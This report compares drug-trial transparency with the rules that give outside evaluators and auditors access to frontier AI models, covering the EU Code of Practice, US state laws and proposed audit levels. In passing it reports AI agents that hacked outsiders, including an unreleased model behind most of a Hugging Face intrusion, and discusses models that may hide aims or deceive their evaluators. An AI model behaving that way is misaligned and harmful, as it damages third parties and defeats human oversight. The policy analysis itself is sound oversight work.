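The FDA has recently begun to disclose more about drugs it rejects. Its plans cover rejection letters, the progress of applications and inspection records (Studna, 2026, *FDA Releases Transparency Roadmap Outlining Disclosure Priorities Across Drug Development*). A planned rule would let the agency release rejection letters without waiting for a request, according to RAPS's *FDA plans rules to rein in drug ads*. These letters would help outsiders check a company's account of why the FDA rejected its drug, but they are far less detailed than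 a trial report.

Europe gives reviewers more access to full reports. Under a 2010 policy, anyone can request clinical study reports from the European Medicines Agency (EMA), and in 2020 the EU's highest court rejected two companies' attempts to keep such reports confidential. The EMA also publishes redacted reports without waiting for requests. It started in 2016, stopped for most drugs in 2018 when Brexit forced it to leave London, and restarted in 2023 with new active substances, so reviewers usually still have to request the reports for older drugs.

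Neither agency routinely gives the public patient-level data. Researchers generally apply for it through platforms such as Vivli or the Yale Open Data Access Project and submit an analysis plan. If a panel approves the plan, they work with the data in a secure online environment. Companies still decide which trials to list. These platforms are more orderly than GSK's arrangement for Study 329, but a trial from the 1990s may not be on any of them.

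Both jurisdictions also require companies and universities to post summary results for many trials in a public registry, usually within a year. The American law allows fines of more than $10,000 a day. Turner and colleagues noted in 2022 that the government had left more than $5 billion in potential fines uncollected. The University of Oxford's Bennett Institute runs an independent tracker, *Who's sharing their clinical trial results?*, because the FDA doesn't publicly track compliance.

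The FDA does send some warnings, such as the noncompliance letters it sent to two companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October 2026 over missing results (Russo, 2026, *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data*). In Europe, national authorities set the penalties, so enforcement has varied by country. GMJ News' *European regulators move to enforce clinical trial transparency rules* (2026) reports that the EMA has begun its own enforcement measures, sooner than campaigners had expected.

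The FDA often asks for further studies after approving a drug, and companies usually complete them despite weak enforcement. RAPS's *Study: Most sponsors complete postmarketing trials, publish results* describes 2026 research which found that companies had completed the required studies for nearly nine in ten of the drugs that had such requirements, and had made most of the results public. But even a small share of missing trials can mislead if most of them failed.

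### Randomisation and registration

Outsiders with access to a trial's records can check what happened in it, but they can't fix a comparison that was unfair from the start. Random assignment gives each patient the same chance of receiving the drug, so the groups differ only by luck in age, severity of illness and anything else that affects recovery, including factors nobody recorded.

*Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* reports that observational studies consistently suggest a lower risk of death among severely ill patients who received Tamiflu, but that no randomised trials could be pooled to test this. In the observational studies, patients who received the drug may have differed from those who did not in other ways that affected their survival.

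For example, suppose 200 people enter hospital with flu and 20 die on the first day, before anyone can treat them. Doctors give Tamiflu to half of the remaining 180, and nine people in each half die later. The drug did nothing, but 10% of the treated patients died (9 of 90), compared with 26% of the untreated ones (29 of 110, counting the first-day deaths). Researchers with accurate treatment times can correct this error, but they can't fully correct for a doctor's unrecorded sense of which patients were likely to survive. Randomising which patients get the drug prevents both problems.

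Registration has to happen before the results are known, so opening an archive later can't replace it. Outsiders can learn from a registry that a trial exists, which lets them ask for its report, and they can see a dated public record of its main measures. If Study 329's extra measures had been registered before the company learned who had taken which drug, nobody would have needed to search for the missing analysis plan.

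Leading medical journals began to require registration in 2005, and registrations rose by 73% in about five months. Turner and colleagues list no registry number for any of the six trials of newer antidepressants that went entirely unpublished. Registration may have made the other trials harder to hide, but several of the six may date from a time when companies felt less pressure to register or publish trials.

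Registering a trial doesn't guarantee that researchers will report it honestly. Some journals still publish trials that were registered late or not at all, and a registry entry can describe a measure so loosely that researchers can choose the details later. Under a stricter system called Registered Reports, journals review the plan and provisionally accept the article before the trial starts, so the result can't affect that decision. More than 300 journals offered this by 2021, but few leading medical journals did.

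A trial protocol also constrains only the choices it covers. Study 329's protocol defined its measures of depression precisely but didn't specify a dictionary for coding side effects, so the company could record suicidal behaviour as "emotional lability" without violating the protocol.

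## Rules on how much access evaluators get

Drug regulators have a legal right to inspect a manufacturer's records, but outside evaluators of AI models have mostly had to accept whatever access developers offered. The most detailed attempt to set a standard is the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

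The Code gives developers a way to comply with the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The Act requires developers of the most advanced models to test them for "systemic risks", such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. It doesn't explicitly require outsiders to do any of the testing, but the Code does. Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that developers may demonstrate compliance with the Act by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign.

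### When developers must bring in outsiders

The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatories, with two exceptions, to have qualified independent evaluators test a model for systemic risks before release.

One exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a model already assessed. The new model must score no higher than the old one on quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and the developer must know of no other reason to think it riskier. This exempts most cheap, small models but shouldn't exempt a new flagship, which normally beats its predecessors.

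The other exception applies if the developer searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still can't appoint anyone suitable. It may then go ahead without outside evaluators, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

After release, signatories must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the model, to its chains of thought and to the version with the fewest safeguards. They may not retaliate, legally or technically, against evaluators who follow the rules, and they can't normally delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. These rules would solve much of the problem of account bans, at least for the evaluators a signatory selects.

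The rules on testing before release don't include the 30-day limit. Under those rules, the developer passes evaluators' reports to the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these rules, only as far as existing confidentiality agreements allow. An agreement like METR's with OpenAI could therefore still keep a finding from the public.

The AI Office receives the developer's full risk report, with redactions only where national security law requires them, and a description of the access outside evaluators had. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples from each relevant test, and the AI Office can ask for more. With only five samples, a fault that spoiled one test run in five would have about a one-in-three chance of not appearing (0.8^5 ≈ 0.33).

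### What counts as enough access

The Code requires "adequate" access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, token probabilities, chains of thought and a version of the model with few safeguards. Evaluators must also get information and time "as appropriate" for the risk and the method. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of enough time for most cases.

Its glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for the purpose, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. Charnock and colleagues turned those three standards into three levels of access:

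| | Level 1: best practice | Level 2 adds: state of the art | Level 3 adds: more innovative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Queries, earlier checkpoints, a version without refusal training, chains of thought, a switch for safety filters | Fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, token probabilities, the filters' responses | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning with a custom objective, direct access to the filters |
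| Training | Topics included and excluded, the model's specification | No additions | Detailed contents of the data and how the developer selected it |
| Deployment | System prompt, tools and permissions | Settings and connections to outside tools | Design of the software that runs the model as an agent |
| Developer's own tests | Brief statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
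| Safeguards | List, design and measured performance | No additions | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules on staff access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

They suggest the first level for minor updates and low-risk models, the second for large gains in ability, and the third for step changes or when the release decision depends on the results. They think developers could provide the second level today.

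Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that other readings of the Code are possible. They treat the first level as the minimum the Code permits, but warn that following best practice won't necessarily be enough to comply. The Code's introduction supports this warning by recognising that appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a simpler method can conclusively rule out the risk. This suggests the second level for a new flagship model.

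Best practice means what developers of these models accept as the best way to assess and reduce risk. If none of them gives evaluators access to activations, a developer can argue that withholding them is best practice. The 20-day example is more useful to evaluators because it doesn't depend on what other companies do.

### What signatories have provided

METR had roughly first-level access to GPT-5.6 Sol, since the access it listed included none of the second level's additions to model access. Charnock and colleagues found that developers had offered some second-level access before, including fine-tuning and token probabilities. The researchers knew of no outside evaluation that had white-box access to a closed model.

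Signatories have often given evaluators less testing time than the rules call for. METR's three weeks with GPT-5, among the longest periods cited earlier, was only 15 business days.

If every outside evaluator of a flagship model got two weeks or less, the developer would have to explain why that was appropriate. The AI Office could ask for the explanation because the risk report must describe the resources evaluators received. But one short test doesn't prove that a developer broke its commitment. The 20 days is only an example, another evaluator may have had longer, and some methods need less time, especially if the evaluator has already built the tests.

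### What the AI Office can enforce

Until 2 August 2026, the AI Office could not penalise developers of general-purpose models. It can now demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

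The AI Act lets the Commission test a model, or appoint independent experts to test it, if documents are not enough to establish whether a company complies. The Commission can request access through an interface or by other technical means, including source code, and can fine a company that refuses. The appointed experts would have legal backing that METR lacked at OpenAI, but the Act doesn't extend it to evaluators in general.

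The AI Office may struggle to use this power widely. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the office's AI safety unit.

The AI Office has started by requesting information. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August. In October the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the requests covered security, the monitoring of how models are used, and external evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) relays a Euronews report that the AI Office wrote to OpenAI and Anthropic about agents that had hacked outsiders, because it found the documents the companies had volunteered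 insufficient.

Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026). The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. Huxiu (2026) argues in *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* that this exclusion may apply to an unreleased model like the one that did most of the hacking of Hugging Face. If so, the AI Office's power to inspect would be weakest for models that outsiders can't test at all.

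### American rules

The United States has no equivalent of the Code. It has voluntary federal arrangements and three state laws aimed mainly at the largest developers.

| Measure | Who checks | What they may see | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal framework under a June 2026 executive order | US government | Leading models, up to 30 days before release | Very little about how the framework works |
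| White House Accord, September 2026 | Outside auditors, which six companies are to hire by 31 December | Whatever each company agrees to | No audit results due yet |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | State officials; no compulsory outside evaluator | Incident reports, usually within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use | Safety frameworks and reports on new models |
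| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State officials; no compulsory outside audit | Reports of critical incidents within 72 hours | Safety frameworks |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 | The developer, through an annual audit | Safety frameworks |

The federal framework is nominally voluntary, but developers may find it hard to refuse officials early access because the government has already intervened in model releases. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes how the Commerce Department used export controls in June to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models for almost three weeks. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Information reported in November that the administration would not release information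 about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what officials test or what would make them object.

The six companies in the White House Accord are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. According to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026), minimum standards for their internal controls are due on 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. A company may therefore choose its auditor and agree on what the auditor can see before those standards exist.

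California's law requires large developers to report the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The requirement still helps readers, because without it they could not tell whether an outside evaluation was never done or was done but not published. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they must generally describe the kind of information they removed and explain why.

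Illinois goes furthest with SB 315, which the law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers. Huxiu adds that the law covers developing models as well as deploying them, although its main disclosure duties begin at deployment. The audits could therefore cover internal models that may fall outside the EU's rules. Their value will depend on which records and systems auditors can demand to see.

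### Four levels of assurance

An annual audit could involve two weeks of queries and interviews or a year inside the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves. These levels describe how sure an auditor can be about a company, unlike Charnock and colleagues' levels, which describe what an evaluator receives to test a model.

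| Level | Length | Access | What auditors could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | A few weeks to a few months | Queries to several versions, chains of thought and token scores; written statements from the company | Abilities that need skilled elicitation, undisclosed systems, any deliberate concealment |
| 2: moderate | Months at least | Grey-box access, samples of training logs, records of computing use, past incidents, interviews across the company | Problems in areas they didn't sample, long-running concealment |
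| 3: high | Several years | White-box access to all models, training data, internal safety messages, authority to examine anything | Sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring itself |
| 4: very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs on all infrastructure, several separate audit teams, inspections at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

At the first level, auditors largely trust what the company tells them. At the second, they rely mainly on evidence they gather themselves, and can catch a company that is careless or reports only its favourable tests. But they still assume the company isn't actively deceiving them.

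The third level is meant to uncover most concealment. An auditor might use records of all the company's computing power to confirm that it had carried out no undisclosed training runs above an agreed size. Someone other than the company would have to pay the auditor. The fourth level is for cases where the reader assumes that the company or country will cheat if it can, as in arms control. Auditors might pay rewards to whistleblowers and take hardware apart to look for tampering.

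Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level as a minimum for all advanced AI and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026, they thought only the first could be achieved immediately. They thought the second might be ready by mid-2026 and the third by early 2027 at best, if companies and funders invested heavily.

METR's autumn investigation of Anthropic's research speed had several features of a second-level audit, but it addressed only one question. A second-level audit would also check whether the company followed its safety policies. METR's ten-day tests of Claude models were shorter than even a typical first-level audit.

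### Whether laws demand evidence that nobody can get

Seth and Sankarapu doubt that tests of behaviour can rule out a hidden aim. Based on a comparison of 21 laws, standards and policies, they argue that many of the new rules require assurance that no such aim exists.

For each one they estimated two things: the access that its accepted evidence presupposes (A) and the access that independent evaluators routinely have (V). They then applied a traffic-light code:

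- Green if V is at least as high as A.
- Amber if V is lower, but controlled access to the model could close the gap.
- Red if V is lower and closing the gap would take methods that nobody yet uses at scale.

Sixteen of the 21 were amber and three were red: California's SB 53, its vetoed predecessor SB 1047, and the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems. Singapore's AI Verify, a testing toolkit, was part green and part amber, and a United Nations resolution was given no colour.

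Much of this depends on judgement. The method ranks documents above queries on a single scale, though the two support different kinds of claim. Seth and Sankarapu acknowledge that the estimate of V also includes a view of what evaluators should be able to obtain. They checked only four of the 21 entries against the original legal texts.

Some of the results are also hard to reconcile. SB 53 and the AI Act's rules for the most advanced models have the same access code (queries plus documents), but one is red and the other amber. The United Arab Emirates' AI strategy is amber even though it has no access code. The Code of Practice is coded as accepting evidence from behaviour alone, but its final text lists activations and gradients among the things evaluators may need.

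The red code for SB 53 is the most doubtful. Seth and Sankarapu quote its requirements for a report on catastrophic risks and prompt notice of incidents. They say such a report is meaningful only if the developer can show that dangerous properties are absent. But a law can usefully require a company to publish what it tested and found, and evaluators can check that against records without proving anything about hidden aims. Seth and Sankarapu also write that SB 53 has no civil penalties, but it allows fines of up to $1 million per violation.

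Their argument fits the EU's Code better, even though they coded it amber. Signatories must justify why the risk of losing control of a model is acceptable, and the Code lists deception among the possible sources of that risk. A developer can hardly do this without some evidence that the model isn't hiding an aim. The auditing games showed that neither conversations nor current interpretability tools provide very strong evidence of that.

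Seth and Sankarapu tested their result by changing the colours of the five most debatable amber entries. They still found no instrument whose claims evaluators could fully verify. This test doesn't check the assumption that each instrument implies a claim about hidden aims, so it should reassure only readers who already accept that assumption.

Their practical advice is sound even if the colours are wrong. They want laws to distinguish bounded claims, such as how often a model shows a particular bias, from claims that something is absent, and to require different evidence for each. They also propose a pilot in which an evaluator tries to reproduce the developer's internal evidence in a secure enclave, judges the result against thresholds fixed in advance, and publishes the outcome even if the attempt fails. They think the simpler parts are feasible for models of up to about 70 billion parameters,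 but not yet for the largest.

### The industry's objections

Charnock and colleagues, citing the leading developers' industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, write that companies increasingly use results from outside testing to show that their models are safe enough to release. Developers don't oppose such testing in itself, and the dispute is mostly about whether a rule should set the terms.

*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2502120009*, a submission in the German parliament's lobby register, objected to an earlier draft of the Code. It argued that giving evaluators enough time, engineering help, computing power and "non-restrictive" access went far beyond current practice, in which companies admit selected assessors under strict security and confidentiality terms. It asked for the Code to accept a variety of approaches. The final version keeps the provisions on time, computing power and engineering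 help, but it replaces "non-restrictive" access with "adequate" access, requires evaluators to protect commercial secrets and lets developers take security into account.

The think tank interface took the opposite side in its *Position Statement*. It wanted outside assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search found nobody qualified. It argued that a predictable requirement would give new evaluation organisations a reason to enter the market. The final Code has nearly the same provision, with a 20-business-day search, but also exempts models that are no riskier than earlier ones.

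Confidentiality is the stronger objection. RUSI's risk ratings suggest that deeper access increases the danger of theft or tampering, and an evaluator who works for several companies could unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. Charnock and colleagues think that controlled interfaces, temporary accounts and non-disclosure agreements can manage most of these risks. But non-disclosure agreements can also restrict what evaluators publish. A narrower agreement could protect a model's design while leaving evaluators free to report what the model did in their tests.

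Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that a first-level audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, a second-level one $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. These figures may be low, since the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of model access to study roughly a week of events. The fees would still be trivial for a company with billions in revenue. They may not be for a small company, but the Code lets small companies ask the AI Office for help.

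Delay probably hurts the largest developers more, since giving evaluators 20 business days with the final version would hold up a release by four weeks. A rule that applied to every developer would reduce the competitive disadvantage of waiting, which a voluntary code can't do while some companies haven't joined it.
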